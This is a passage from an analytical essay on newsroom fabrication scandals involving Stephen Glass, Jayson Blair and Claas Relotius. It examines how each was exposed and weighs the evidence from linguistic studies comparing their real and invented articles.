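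A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence when the thing would almost certainly be on record if it existed. A search engine in 1998 could miss a real company, and a real company could have an unlisted number, but a large software firm in California could hardly avoid both the tax board and the secretary of state. The lack of both records was enough to show that Jukt Micronics, at least as Glass described it, did not exist. It did not show who had invented the company, because the same records would have been missing if a teenage hacker had made it up and fooled a credulous reporter.

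Forbes presented its findings to Lane on Friday 8 May, according to *Forbes smokes out fake New Republic story on hackers* (Penenberg, 1998). When Lane asked for proof, Glass produced more forgeries. The voices on the voicemail boxes were oddly altered, and the number for Jukt Micronics was his brother's cell phone. The company's new website, which included a letter complaining about the article, was on AOL's pages for members. Lane told CBS News that he doubted it the second he saw it, because Silicon Valley companies did not put their websites there. A forged company needed a phone line and a web address that other people could examine, whereas forged notes had only to agree with an article.

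Lane made Glass take him to Bethesda, Maryland, to see where the conference had been held. Glass picked a building he had never entered and insisted that there had been tables around the edge of the room. Someone who worked there told Lane that the conference had not taken place. According to the court, Lane was now convinced that Glass was lying. Glass might have blamed a source for inventing Jukt Micronics, but he could not blame one for inventing the conference because he claimed to have attended it. On Saturday Lane confronted him with evidence that his brother had posed as a source. Glass admitted that he had fabricated the article, and Lane fired him.

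Glass's exposure did not depend on noticing how a liar writes. But Penenberg told Robertson that his own editors would have questioned a phrase like "a big-time California software firm", asking which city the firm was in and whether it was publicly traded. A rival might be expected to say so, but the questions are good. "Hack Heaven" is full of names, which would make it look truthful to a reader who simply counted specifics, as the verifiability approach suggests. It gives fewer details that would help someone find the people and things it names.

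The magazine's staff then spent several weeks re-reporting all of Glass's articles. They underlined confirmed phrases in blue, false ones in red, and those they could not settle in pencil. Lane concluded that 27 of the 42 articles contained fabrications. Glass later identified four more, which Lane had not suspected, in his application to the California bar. The investigation had missed these even though it included a private investigator and the staff already knew that Glass had fabricated stories.

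### The language of the fabricated articles

Glass published both true and invented articles in one magazine, so the two can be compared with the author held constant. In *Lying in Print*, Smith (2026) compared 12 articles she classed as fabricated with 11 she classed as verified. Together they contain 55,786 words and punctuation marks, 41,114 of them in the fabricated articles. She counted 14 kinds of word, such as nouns, pronouns and emphatic terms, and looked at negation separately.

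Nouns made up 24.86 percent of the fabricated articles and 26.80 percent of the verified ones. The fabricated articles had more verbs and pronouns, especially third-person pronouns such as "he" and "they". They also used "no" more than twice as often. The last column of the table gives the log-likelihood, which is higher when the difference between the two rates is harder to explain by chance. Smith treated values above 3.84 as significant.

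| Feature | Fabricated, per 10,000 tokens | Verified, per 10,000 tokens | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 2,486 | 2,680 | 15.92 |
| All pronouns | 547 | 468 | 13.39 |
| Third-person pronouns | 407 | 343 | 11.79 |
| "No" | 22.6 | 9.5 | 11.13 |
| All negations counted | 122 | 91 | 9.28 |
| Softeners such as "just" and "almost" | 27 | 14 | 8.70 |
| Verbs | 1,603 | 1,509 | 6.13 |

She then read samples of up to 30 lines containing each of four words and judged whether the word expressed an attitude or stated a fact. "Just" expressed an attitude in 90 percent of the fabricated lines and 25 percent of the verified ones, and "most" did so in 77 percent and 63 percent. In the fabricated articles, Glass usually expressed these attitudes in his own voice (87 percent of the time for "most"), while in the verified ones they came mainly from people he quoted. Smith concludes that Glass's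 inventions were more personal and story-like than his reporting, and notes that an earlier study of Jayson Blair, a reporter at *The New York Times*, had similar results.

Some of these results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. The 14 kinds of word and six counts of negation make 20 tests, and a simple correction raises the significance threshold from 3.84 to about 9.1. Nouns, pronouns and "no" are well above it, negation as a whole is just above it, and softeners and verbs are below it. The negation result is also less surprising than the others, because Hauch's synthesis had found slightly more negation in deceptive accounts. However, "no" alone accounts for over 40 percent of the difference here, and "never" was marginally rarer in the fabricated articles.

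The test also treats every word as an independent observation, a more serious problem that the correction does not address. Words in the same article share a subject and often phrasing. One passage Smith quotes contains "no evidence", "no quote" and "no account" within two sentences, which is three of the 93 uses of "no" in the fabricated set. A single article, about the drug-education programme DARE, provides 23 percent of the fabricated words. For most purposes, the sample size is therefore 23 articles rather than 55,786 tokens.

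Suppose the average article in each group had the same share of nouns as the group as a whole. By a rough calculation, an ordinary comparison of 12 articles with 11 would not find the gap of 1.94 percentage points significant if the standard deviation between articles were more than about 2.2 points. Variation of that size seems quite possible between an article on dairy subsidies and one on taxi drivers. Smith gives only totals for each group, so her figures don't show whether the articles varied that much.

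The fabricated and verified articles also differ in length, date and subject. The fabricated articles average about 2,900 words and the verified ones about 1,100. Counting per 10,000 tokens corrects for the amount of text, but a long feature has more room for characters and scenes, which require more pronouns and verbs. Nine of the 11 verified articles date from before 1997, and 11 of the 12 fabricated ones from 1997 or 1998. Many of the verified articles are about legislation and campaigns. Glass may have written differently because he was inventing, or because he had become a star and got more space for livelier subjects.

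Some of the labels are also wrong. Smith's verified group includes "The Hall Monitor", which contains the invented quotation about the congressman, and "Deliverance", in which Glass falsely accused a computer company's employee of an anti-Semitic slur. Four more of her verified articles appeared after he had begun fabricating, and his testimony that all but a handful of the 42 were tainted casts some doubt on them too. Such mislabelling would normally make two groups look more alike, so it probably didn't create the differences, but "verified" is too strong a word for the comparison group.

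The findings about "most" and "just" are the least secure. Smith did all the coding herself, apparently knowing which articles were fabricated, and tested its reliability by recoding a fifth of the lines later. Agreement of over 90 percent shows that she was consistent, but not that somebody else would code the lines the same way. Her coding manual gives "most of the people" as an example of a neutral use, yet she treats "Most of my peers", from a fabricated article, as evaluative. The counts are also small. "Just" occurs only 16 times in the verified articles, so the 25 percent coded as evaluative is at most four uses. Her reported split of those uses, 8 percent in Glass's voice and 92 percent in quotations, is impossible with four or fewer.

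Among these 23 articles, the invented ones had proportionally fewer nouns, more pronouns and more uses of "no", and they read more like stories. It is unclear whether invention itself caused these differences, and one writer's articles aren't enough to establish what other fabricators do.

An editor in 1998 could have done little with it anyway. To know what was normal for Glass, she would have needed a set of his articles that she knew to be true, and the magazine began sorting the true from the false only after it had caught him. Without such a set, the shift towards livelier prose would have looked like a young writer improving. In an article as short as "Hack Heaven", the difference in how often he used "no" comes to about three uses instead of one.

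## Jayson Blair at The New York Times, 2002–2003

Jayson Blair was 23 when he became a reporter at *The New York Times* in 1999. In October 2002 the paper's two top editors moved him to the national desk, where he covered the sniper attacks around Washington and, from March 2003, the families of American soldiers in Iraq. Blair wrote mostly about real people but often falsely claimed to have met them, whereas Glass had invented people and companies that appeared in no records.

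### What the paper's investigation found

Blair resigned on 1 May 2003, and five of the paper's reporters then examined the 73 articles he had published since joining the national desk. According to *The Language of Fake News* (Grieve and Woodfield, 2023), they drew on more than 150 interviews and went through his phone logs, expense reports and emails. They found fabrication or plagiarism in 37 of the articles. These often had a false dateline, the place name at the top of a story that indicates where the reporter was. The reporters only spot-checked his earlier work, so the total among the more than 600 articles he wrote over four years is probably higher.

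On 27 March 2003, the paper printed Blair's account of a visit to the father of Jessica Lynch, a soldier missing in Iraq, at the family home in Palestine, West Virginia. Blair described the father overcome by emotion on a porch overlooking tobacco fields and cow pastures, but the house had no such view. He also wrote that Lynch's brother was in the National Guard, when he was in the Army, and that the family had a long military history, which it did not. He filed five articles about the Lynches from West Virginia without ever going there. Almost all of these details were verifiable, although according to the verifiability approach, liars tend to avoid details that can be checked.

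Plagiarism eventually exposed Blair. On 18 April the *San Antonio Express-News* published an interview by Macarena Hernandez with the Texas family of another missing soldier. Blair's front-page article about the same family appeared eight days later, and Hernandez, who had interned at the *Times* with him, noticed that the details were very similar. Her editor wrote to the *Times* on 29 April, and *The Washington Post* reported the story the next day. The family said that Blair had never interviewed them. There was no earlier text to compare with the scene on the Lynches' porch, which had gone unchallenged for a month.

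### Warnings in separate hands

Jonathan Landman, who ran the metropolitan desk, knew the most about Blair's mistakes. In January 2002 he gave Blair a harsh evaluation that stressed his extremely high correction rate. That spring he urged senior colleagues to end Blair's employment. EBSCO's *New York Times Reporter Jayson Blair Is Exposed as a Fraud* quotes one of his warnings: "We have to stop Jayson from writing for the Times. Right now." Blair took a leave of absence instead. When Blair returned, Landman watched him closely, and Blair published less and needed fewer corrections. He then moved from Landman's desk to sports and later to national news.

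A correction records an error that somebody noticed and reported. Blair may well have been more careful under Landman, but editors could not detect an invented scene from his falling correction rate if nobody had disputed it.

Blair's expense claims were better evidence because they could show where he had been. William Woo, a former newspaper editor, writes in Nieman Reports that Blair claimed for a meal in Washington but attached a receipt from a restaurant in Brooklyn. An administrative assistant, rather than an editor who knew his assignments, reviewed the claims. Comparing the receipts with his datelines would have checked his location without relying on his notes. The paper's phone and email records also suggested that he was in New York, but apparently nobody consulted them for this purpose until the investigation.

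Other warnings came from public officials. In a front-page article on 30 October 2002, Blair cited anonymous sources to suggest that a quarrel between law enforcement agencies had cut short the questioning of a sniper suspect who was about to confess. Officials vehemently denied it. The next day the *Times* ran another article by Blair, headlined "Prosecutor Says U.S. Involvement Did Not Block Sniper Confession", which the investigation did not list among the false ones. Later, a Virginia prosecutor called a press conference to reject a front-page article in which Blair named the younger suspect as the main gunman. Officials sometimes deny true stories, so to settle the matter an editor would have had to identify the anonymous sources and speak to them.

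The investigation found that Blair's editors had failed to pass on their concerns about him. A muddled receipt or an angry prosecutor is easy to explain away in isolation, but the receipt is harder to dismiss for someone who also knows that the reporter's previous editor wanted him gone.

### Why few of his subjects complained

The investigators also pointed to a lack of complaints from the people Blair had misrepresented. Some of the reasons are easy to guess. One family had a daughter missing in Iraq, which was more urgent than correcting a newspaper's description of the view from their porch. Many relatives lived far from New York and may never have seen the articles. Blair also took material from other reporters, so people could recognise in his stories things they had told another reporter.

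His inventions about these families were mostly harmless, and some were flattering. Glass's subjects had complained when he made them look bad, and the officials who disputed the sniper stories had a similar reason to object. People seem to complain more because an article offends them than because it is false, so a sympathetic invention is probably safer for its author than a hostile one. If the paper had routinely called some subjects after publication, as Graves recommends, one question to the Lynches about the reporter's visit would have exposed the fabrication.

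### Normal accidents and the first warning

Woo explains the failure with normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in a 1984 book on high-risk technologies such as nuclear power. Perrow calls accidents "normal" when the way an organisation works makes them inevitable. Such organisations have interactive complexity, meaning that their many parts affect one another in unexpected ways, and tight coupling, meaning that trouble in one part spreads before anyone can stop it. Woo also draws on the sociologist Barry Turner, who studied 84 accidents in Britain and found that disasters typically have an incubation period, in which unnoticed problems accumulate and important facts lie buried among unimportant ones.

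Lasorsa and Dai (2007) applied both theories to ten prominent cases of deception at major American news organisations. They describe an incubation period in which editors overlook a "first flag", an early reason for suspicion that often concerns the reporter's earliest work. Woo gives the example of Patricia Smith, a *Boston Globe* columnist who invented people and events. Some warnings about her dated from more than a dozen years earlier, when she worked at a Chicago newspaper. Blair had fabricated material as an intern at the *Globe* in 1999, but this became public only after he resigned from the *Times*.

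Editors may overlook such warnings because most aren't followed by serious harm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called a related process the "normalization of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 when a rubber seal failed. NASA had found problems with the seals on seven of the previous year's nine flights, but every shuttle had returned safely. Blair's corrections may have had a similar effect, since none caused a disaster. Woo also argues that safety measures can make matters worse. Blair improved under supervision, which restored his editors' confidence in him, and they gave him bigger stories.

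The theory fits only part of the case. Interactive complexity fairly describes a newsroom in which one person held the receipts, another knew the correction rate and a third assigned the stories. Tight coupling explains the false articles less well, because editors had six months to intervene. It fits the aftermath better, when online leaks and an angry staff meeting fed a wider revolt and both top editors resigned within five weeks of Blair's resignation. Blair also acted deliberately, as Woo acknowledges, and he tried to avoid detection, which makes his case different from a mechanical failure.

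The first flag is also much easier to recognise in hindsight. Plenty of honest reporters must have had a bad evaluation or a run of corrections early in their careers, and a study of only people who were caught cannot show how often such a flag is a false alarm.

### What the Siegal committee changed

The *Times* set up a 28-member committee under Allan Siegal, an assistant managing editor, to review how the newsroom worked. The committee wanted to guarantee that no rogue journalist could again "exploit our disconnectedness, or our failure to share warning signs", according to Nieman Reports' *The Siegal Committee Report*. The Los Angeles Times' *New York Times to Add Ombudsman to Its Staff* reports that the committee also described "a climate of isolation, intimidation, favoritism and unrelenting pressure".

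In July 2003 the new executive editor, Bill Keller, announced three new posts: a public editor to examine coverage and review readers' complaints, a standards editor, and an editor to oversee hiring and career development. The Associated Press reported that the paper would also re-examine its policies on datelines, bylines and anonymous sources. PBS (2003) reported that Siegal became standards editor that September and that Daniel Okrent, a former editor of *Life* magazine, became the first public editor.

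*Preserving Our Readers’ Trust* (2005), the report of a second New York Times committee under Siegal, considered anonymous sources and the paper's error rate. Its recommendations included fact-checking and systematic error tracking. Tracking addresses the disconnect between desks fairly directly, because Blair's national editors would have learned what Landman knew from a record that followed a reporter from desk to desk.

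The Times still had a standards editor when Grieve and Woodfield wrote, but its publisher, Arthur Sulzberger, abolished the post of public editor in 2017, arguing that readers on social media now collectively served as a watchdog. Grieve and Woodfield doubt that readers could detect inventions like Blair's, and their doubt seems reasonable, since someone in Ohio had no way of knowing what the Lynches could see from their porch. A public editor who waited for complaints might not have learned of the fabrication either.

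### The language of Blair's articles

The investigation gave Grieve and Woodfield an unusually good set of texts for comparing one author's real and fabricated articles. They excluded co-written articles and those under 300 words, which left 36 fabricated and 28 real ones. All of them date from the same six months, so changes in the writer's style over time are less of a problem than in Smith's study of Glass. The comparison is still imperfect, because Blair may have copied some of the "fabricated" prose from other reporters.

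A program measured 49 features of each article, mostly grammatical ones such as its rate of nouns, pronouns or passive verbs. Grieve and Woodfield compared the real and fabricated articles using a statistic called Cliff's delta. For nouns, this is the share of the 1,008 possible pairs of a real and a fabricated article in which the real one has the higher rate, minus the share in which the fabricated one does. It is 0 if neither group tends to have the higher rate, and 1 if every real article has a higher rate than every fabricated one. The result was 0.49, so the real article had the higher rate in about three-quarters of the pairs.

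Grieve and Woodfield treated values below 0.147 as negligible, and 28 of the 49 features exceeded that threshold. The table lists some of them. Except for word length, the figures are rates per hundred words for the median article in each group. "Held" means that the difference stayed above the threshold when they compared only the sniper stories.

| Feature | Real | Fabricated | Cliff's delta | Held in sniper stories? |
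|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average word length, in letters | 4.84 | 4.68 | 0.56 | Yes |
| Nouns | 32.5 | 30.0 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Emphatic words | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.41 | Yes |
| Present-tense verbs | 2.02 | 2.63 | 0.36 | Yes |
| Verbs such as "decide" and "determine" | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.30 | Yes |
| First-person pronouns | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Third-person pronouns | 2.88 | 3.92 | 0.27 | No |
| Passives that name who acted | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.22 | No |

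Grieve and Woodfield link 23 of the 28 features to information density, or how much detail a writer packs into each sentence. Blair's real articles had longer words and more nouns, often in long phrases, while his fabricated ones used more pronouns, verbs and adverbs. Grieve and Woodfield suggest that he wrote the fabrications in a hurry and had less real information to include. A denser style would also have forced him to invent more.

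Grieve and Woodfield interpret the other five features as signs of conviction. In his real articles, Blair made more predictions with "will" and "would" and more often made clear who had done what. In the fabricated ones, he wrote more about people with no official role, many of them unnamed. He introduced statements with "says" 56 times in the fabricated articles and only once in the real ones, where he otherwise wrote "said". They think the present tense may inadvertently reveal doubt about the quotation.

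I doubt that last interpretation. Feature writers often use "says" simply because it makes a scene feel immediate, and both examples that Grieve and Woodfield quote come from features about soldiers' families. Most of the fabricated articles don't contain the word.

In Hauch's synthesis, first-person pronouns were slightly more common in true accounts, but in Blair's articles they were more common in fabricated ones. About 99 percent of Blair's first-person pronouns are inside quotations, so the difference reflects how his invented speakers talked and is weak evidence of how a liar refers to himself.

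### How much of the difference is topic

Blair fabricated all 13 of the articles in the set about the war's effects at home, so anything typical of stories about worried families would look like a sign of fabrication. Grieve and Woodfield therefore repeated the comparison with only the sniper stories, 25 real and 20 fabricated. Fourteen of the 28 differences held, including nine of the ten largest, and the rest were in the same direction. Differences in information density held up more often than those in conviction, at 12 of 23 compared with two of five.

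This is weaker support than it may seem. Grieve and Woodfield did no significance tests, because they had all the articles that met their criteria rather than a sample. That is reasonable if the aim is only to describe those articles, but it doesn't show how many of the differences could be due to chance. If 36 of the 64 articles were labelled "fabricated" at random, a rough calculation suggests that about 15 of the 49 features would still pass the threshold of 0.147. The actual total of 28 is well above that, and the differences in word length and nouns are large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

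Randomly labeling the 45 sniper stories would produce about 20 such differences, since smaller groups vary more by chance. Grieve and Woodfield found 18, including four that were negligible in the full set, so the number alone is not evidence of a real difference. The largest differences in the full set persisted in the sniper stories, which is more encouraging, though these stories make up most of that set.

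Stories on the same topic can also be of different kinds. Fourteen of the 25 real sniper stories appeared in the first four weeks, when Blair was reporting arrests and court hearings, but only four of the 20 fabricated ones did. A typical real article is "Virginia Indicts Young Sniper Suspect on Murder Charges", while one of the later fabrications is "Peace and Answers Eluding Victims of the Sniper Attacks". A court report naturally has more formal nouns and more sentences about what a judge will decide. The fabricated sniper stories were also longer, averaging about 880 words compared with 730 for the real ones, based on the word counts Grieve and Woodfield list.

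Even if the differences were real, they would have been little use to Blair's editors. A quarter of the fabricated articles had about as many nouns as the typical real one, or more. A cut-off that wrongly flagged a quarter of his real articles would have caught between half and three-quarters of the fabricated ones.

### Blair compared with Glass

Both men's fabrications were longer than their real articles, with fewer nouns and more pronouns. Smith considers the two sets of results broadly similar, though she can't compare the figures directly because the studies used different measures. She also writes that Blair's fabricated articles used conventional quotation and attribution less, but Grieve and Woodfield found slightly more quoted text in them, 14 percent of the words compared with 12.5 percent in the real ones.

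The studies differ most on how certain the writers sounded. Grieve and Woodfield report that Blair's fabrications showed less conviction than his real work, whereas Smith found that Glass asserted more in his own voice when inventing. Some of this contrast may come from how the researchers interpreted similar evidence. Both writers used more softening words, such as "almost", in their fabrications, but Grieve and Woodfield treat these as signs of uncertainty in Blair, while Smith treats them as persuasion in Glass.

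Grieve and Woodfield thought conviction was more likely than density to be a general marker of fabricated news, because it seems more directly connected with the intent to deceive. If Smith is right about Glass, a detector that looked for hesitant prose would not have flagged his articles. The stylistic traits that Blair and Glass share also tend to distinguish magazine-style feature articles from plain news reports, and both men were writing more feature articles by the time they were fabricating most.

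Francis (2024), in *Variation between credible and non-credible news across topics*, compared credible and deceptive news about the economy, entertainment, health, science and sports. She found that the linguistic differences between them varied by topic, which is another reason to doubt that there is a general style of lying.

Grieve and Woodfield attribute Blair's style to his purpose and working conditions. Their theory therefore gives no reason to expect a writer's style to change when they honestly believe a false statement, such as a confabulated quotation.

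### Where false stories came from and whom they quoted

Lasorsa and Dai also compared the false stories in their ten cases with authentic ones. The false stories were more likely to come from a remote place, to cover a subject on which sources expect secrecy, and to appear on the front page or a magazine cover. They cited more sources, a wider variety of them, and more who were hard to trace.

Much of this fits Blair, who wrote as if from West Virginia without going there and attributed front-page scoops to anonymous investigators. Distance and secrecy both make an outside check harder. The large number of sources is more surprising, since editors tend to take it as a sign of solid reporting, but a fabricator can add another source with very little effort. Front-page placement may partly reflect which cases become known, because a front-page invention has more readers who might recognise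 it and causes a bigger scandal when exposed.

Lasorsa and Dai suggest that editors use these patterns to prevent deception. But much excellent foreign and investigative reporting would fit the same patterns, so they are better for choosing which stories to check than for judging whether a reporter is honest.

Lasorsa and Lewis (2010), in *Reports, inferences, and judgments in deceptive and legitimate news stories*, classified individual statements instead. A report states a fact, an inference makes an assumption, and a judgment evaluates something. Deceptive articles had a lower proportion of reports and more inferences and judgments than a random sample of apparently legitimate articles from the same news organisations and period. Blair's article about the Lynches contains an inference that only the father could have confirmed or denied, that it was "almost as if he wanted to talk about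 anything" except his missing daughter.

However, the comparison did not match authors. Woo observes that Blair, Glass, Patricia Smith and several other exposed journalists were all valued for their storytelling rather than their reporting. Such writers may use more inferences and judgments than their colleagues even when everything they write is true.

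## Claas Relotius at Der Spiegel, 2011–2018

Claas Relotius wrote about 60 articles for the German news weekly *Der Spiegel* and its website, first as a freelancer and from April 2017 on the staff. He won about 40 journalism prizes. His articles went through the magazine's fact-checking department, the Dokumentation, which was probably the largest in the world, according to CJR's *How Der Spiegel was deceived by a fabulist* (2019). On 19 December 2018, the magazine announced that he had been inventing people, interviews and scenes.

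A commission of one outside journalist, Brigitte Fehrle, and two of the magazine's own editors investigated for about five months. Its final report, Der Spiegel's *Der Fall Relotius* (2019), gives only the newsroom's side because Relotius declined through his lawyer to talk to the commission. In *The Relotius Scandal*, Fehrle writes that almost all of his texts turned out to be incorrect or completely false.

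### What the checkers checked

The commission counted about 80 staff in Der Spiegel's fact-checking department, of whom about 50 verified articles; press reports usually put the number of checkers at 60. Very few of the checkers ever saw Relotius's work. Most worked in teams that specialised in a subject. Relotius wrote for the Society section, which published long narrative features from all over the world and since 2001 had had one checker of its own and a half-time assistant. The checker handled every feature himself and rarely asked the specialists for help. His colleagues noticed that his manuscripts were "white", meaning that he had marked hardly any corrections on them.

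The rules were also looser for features than for news. Descriptions of places and social settings needed only limited verification. A spokesman quoted by CJR said the process did not include contacting the people in an article. A checker would therefore look up a town's population but take the reporter's word for what someone there had said. When a colleague later warned the Society checker about Relotius, the checker replied that beyond ordinary verification he had to believe the author.

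Public facts such as election results can be checked against records, but at first the only evidence for a scene a reporter claims to have witnessed is the reporter's word. Clemens Höges, a member of the commission, wrote soon after the scandal broke that it is hard to verify completely what a man in the desert did one night. That is true, but most of Relotius's scenes included other people, many of whom could have been telephoned. DW's *Der Spiegel files suit against fallen star* (2018) notes that some were public figures. Relotius told editors that he had mislaid or forgotten recordings of some interviews, including one with the parents of the American football player Colin Kaepernick, and they accepted this.

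Relotius mostly steered his checker away from his inventions, whereas Glass had forged notes to satisfy his checkers. He asked for help with minor points he said he was unsure of, and said others didn't need to be looked up because he had them from the local police. If something was contradictory or impossible to verify, he said he had seen it himself or read the files on the spot. Der Spiegel's commission also documented his attempts to influence the online publication or English translation of six articles. Most of his stories took place outside Europe, so an article that stayed in German was unlikely to reach the people in it.

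### The article about Fergus Falls

One of those six articles was "In a Small Town", from March 2017. The magazine had sent Relotius to Fergus Falls, a Minnesota town of about 13,000 people, to explain why rural Americans had voted for Donald Trump. He stayed about three weeks. According to the magazine's account, quoted in MPR News' *German reporter messes with Fergus Falls, now he's out of a job* (2018), he emailed colleagues that he was stuck, and later admitted he had known nobody would reprimand him for dropping the story.

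Two residents, Michele Anderson and Jake Krohn, checked the 7,300-word article on and off for more than a year. In *When a Der Spiegel reporter fabricated stories about Fergus Falls*, they list the 11 falsehoods they considered most absurd. The table sorts some of these by how a checker in Hamburg could probably have found them.

| In the article | What the residents found | Likely check |
|---|---|---|
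| 70.4 percent of the town voted for Trump | 62.6 percent did | Desk: election results |
| The bus rolls towards a dark forest | The town is on the prairie, among grass and lakes | Desk: satellite images |
| The diner's window looks out on a power plant with six towers | The plant has one smokestack and is almost two miles away, behind a hill | Desk: map and photographs |
| The city administrator watches the Super Bowl in a crowded pub | The pub did not open on Sundays | Desk: opening hours and a calendar |
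| The cinema has sold out *American Sniper*, a two-year-old film | It last showed the film in February 2015 | Call to the cinema |
| The administrator wears a pistol at work and has never seen the ocean | He does not carry a gun at work and has seen the ocean "many times" | Call to the administrator |
| Maria Rodriguez owns a restaurant and has kidney disease | She is a waitress there and has never had the disease | Call to the restaurant |
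| Her son Israel, 15, faces prejudice at school | Her son is called Pablo and was in his second year of college | Call to the restaurant |
| High school students visit Trump Tower on a trip to New York | Nobody they asked knew of such a trip | Call to the school |

Schuler adds in *Telling it like it is* that the article also got distances wrong. Relotius did get the town's population, its average temperature, the names of businesses and the administrator's age right. A checker is most likely to look up facts of this kind, so the wrong vote share is surprising.

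If the checker had caught the wrong vote share, he would presumably have changed 70.4 to 62.6, and the article would have appeared with the invented pistol still in it. Desk checks of public facts can expose a fabricator only if somebody treats the errors as evidence about the writer. Der Spiegel's commission thought that the errors the checker missed in Relotius's articles, taken together, might have led to a different view of the articles. The department's heads concluded that very careful checking could have uncovered the fabrications, but only if the checkers had been sceptical of him from the start.

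A checker could have phoned the people in Relotius's articles without any such suspicion. Maria Rodriguez, for example, could have said that Relotius had only taken her photograph. Steffen Klusmann, the incoming editor-in-chief, said at first that most likely nobody could have discovered the fraud, according to the Hudson Institute's *How America's Scornful Elites Helped One of the Worst Media Liars Ever*. That is hard to believe, because the article's main character worked at city hall, where a checker could have called.

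The caller would have had to ask about more than one detail, though. The article opens with a sign at the edge of town reading "Mexicans Keep Out", which the magazine later said Relotius had invented. In a passage translated by MPR News, the article has the administrator say that the sign stood there a few days earlier, that he did not see it and that it was probably the work of stupid kids. If the caller had asked only about the sign, the administrator's honest answer that he had never seen it would have matched the article.

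The residents were angry about how the article portrayed their town, but they explain how they checked each point. The cinema's manager gave them the dates of the film, and the mayor, who owned the pub, confirmed that it had been closed. They were more cautious about "Neil Becker", a power plant worker, because the man in the photograph was Doug Becker of the delivery company UPS and they had not yet been able to interview him. The mayor told the Star Tribune (*German journalist admits to fabricating 2017 article on Fergus Falls*, 2018) that Relotius had visited other towns in the region and might have blended people and places. Some of the false details may therefore be real observations that he moved from those towns to Fergus Falls, as the volunteers in Loconte and Kleinberg's experiment did with their own memories.

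### Warnings before November 2018

The town's administrator, Andrew Bremseth, wrote to Relotius about the errors and got no reply. He told the Star Tribune that he contacted nobody else at the magazine because he thought the town had no recourse. In April 2017 Anderson tweeted at the magazine, asking why Relotius had spent time in the town "if he was just going to write fiction", but nobody there noticed the tweet.

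Der Spiegel's commission counted three clear warnings that reached the magazine. The first came in November 2015 from a reader who had used Google to check a short article about an Englishwoman whose vase was really a First World War shell. The woman and the shell were real, but Relotius had apparently copied the most dramatic details from British newspapers, including the false claim that the shell was live. The reader's email went to the editor-in-chief and to Matthias Geyer, the head of the Society section. Neither asked the checkers to look into it, and the reader never got an answer. Geyer told the commission he couldn't remember the email.

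The second warning came from the magazine's own television company. In April 2017 its reporters went to Iraq and found "Nadim", one of two young suicide bombers in an article by Relotius. His name and prison differed from those in the article, and he was probably not the other boy's brother. A senior television editor was sure he had mentioned this in passing to one of the heads of the Society section, but all of them denied hearing it. Relotius then came to the editing room with explanations, and at his request the film's author changed the boy's name to "Nadim". The television team did not pursue the matter, partly because they assumed the Dokumentation had checked the article.

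Something similar happened in July 2018, when a reader sent Relotius a copy of his article about death-row executions with the doubtful passages marked. He replied the next day, thanked her for her interest and talked her out of her suspicion that he had made the story up. As with Blair, nobody put these warnings together. Several of them also ended with Relotius, who could answer the complaints and keep them from going further.

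### How Juan Moreno exposed him

The third warning came from Juan Moreno, a freelancer who worked regularly for the magazine. In autumn 2018 Geyer had him and Relotius write "Jaeger's Border" together. Moreno reported on migrants travelling through Mexico, and Relotius on an Arizona militia that was supposedly hunting migrants. Moreno already had some reason to doubt Relotius. In 2013 he had noticed that an article by Relotius in another magazine gave an economist's age as 46, when Moreno knew the man was over 70.

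On 13 November Moreno wrote in an email that a photographer who had worked in the border region for 20 years had never got such access to a militia. The next day he saw the page layout with its photographs and spent the night searching online. The man Relotius called Chris Jaeger appeared in *The New York Times* as Chris Maloof, and the photograph of him was from 2016. An American journalist had infiltrated a militia and written about men with nicknames like those in Relotius's draft.

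Moreno told Geyer on 16 November that Relotius had falsified his part of the story, and two days later he sent his evidence, including a link to Maloof's Instagram profile. Der Spiegel's commission judged that anyone in charge could have exposed Relotius at that point by writing to Maloof or calling the photographer. Instead, Moreno's superiors gave his email to Relotius and asked him for a written response. They did not show Moreno that response until 10 December.

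By then Moreno had gone to find the militiamen at his own expense, while in the United States on another assignment. On 30 November he drove some 700 kilometres from Las Vegas to see Tim Foley, who appeared in the article as "Nailer". Moreno showed him a photograph of Relotius, and Foley said on video that he did not know the man. Maloof said the same a few days later and showed the camera that his hands did not have the tattoos Relotius had described. On the day of Foley's interview, the magazine published a cover story on climate change with passages by Relotius from the Pacific island nation of Kiribati, which he had never visited.

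When editors showed Relotius the videos on 9 December, he showed them an email from Foley's wife on his phone. She had written to ask how he could publish a long story about the militia without having been there, and he had altered her message so that it seemed to confirm a meeting. Ullrich Fichtner, who was about to become an editor-in-chief, found the email persuasive and questioned the videos. Relotius had also produced an email from another supposed militiaman. To show that such emails could be faked, Moreno had a friend open an account whose address differed by one digit and write to the magazine that everything Relotius said was true and that "we killed three Mexicans today".

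Moreno also suggested looking in Relotius's work account for the original of Mrs Foley's email. On 13 December, after Relotius had begun to talk to a colleague, the magazine opened the account and found that he had doctored the email. He confessed the same afternoon.

Moreno's superiors had several reasons for disbelieving him. Relotius was the section's star, whereas Moreno was a freelancer whom the magazine could drop at almost any time. Fehrle writes that people suspected Moreno of jealousy. He had made this easier to believe by asking to write the story alone and then apologising for his vanity. Geyer and Fichtner said he presented his case badly, though the commission thought his email was clear enough. Fichtner also distrusted the witnesses, who spent their free time patrolling for migrants and might have had reasons to lie. Höges considered this conceivable but unlikely.

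Most of these doubts were reasonable, but the Society section should have investigated them, and it made no inquiries of its own. Lane had gone in person to check Glass's story, whereas Relotius's editors compared his documents with Moreno's and tried to decide which man to believe. The editors also had something to lose. Fichtner had discovered Relotius as a writer, and CJR's *Changes at Der Spiegel, soul-searching in German media* (2019) reports that Fichtner and Geyer were both about to be promoted. The commission found no sign that anyone at the magazine had known of the fraud.

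### Stories that seemed too perfect

After the scandal, several people said that the articles had been too good to be true. CJR mentions an embattled abortion clinic where Tom Petty's "I Won't Back Down" happened to be playing. Klaus Brinkbäumer, the editor-in-chief at the time, told the commission that the opening of the article about the Iraqi boys had struck him as all too perfect, because he had interviewed prisoners in such countries and knew how those meetings usually went. But the article itself raised the same doubts, which reassured him. The administrator's remark about the sign in Fergus Falls has much the same effect.

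Dirk Kurbjuweit, another senior editor, once commissioned an article from Relotius, gave him contacts and followed the work closely. Kurbjuweit was disappointed with the result because it lacked a story and was "not a real Relotius". This is only one editor's recollection, but it suggests that Relotius's articles were duller when an editor supervised him closely.

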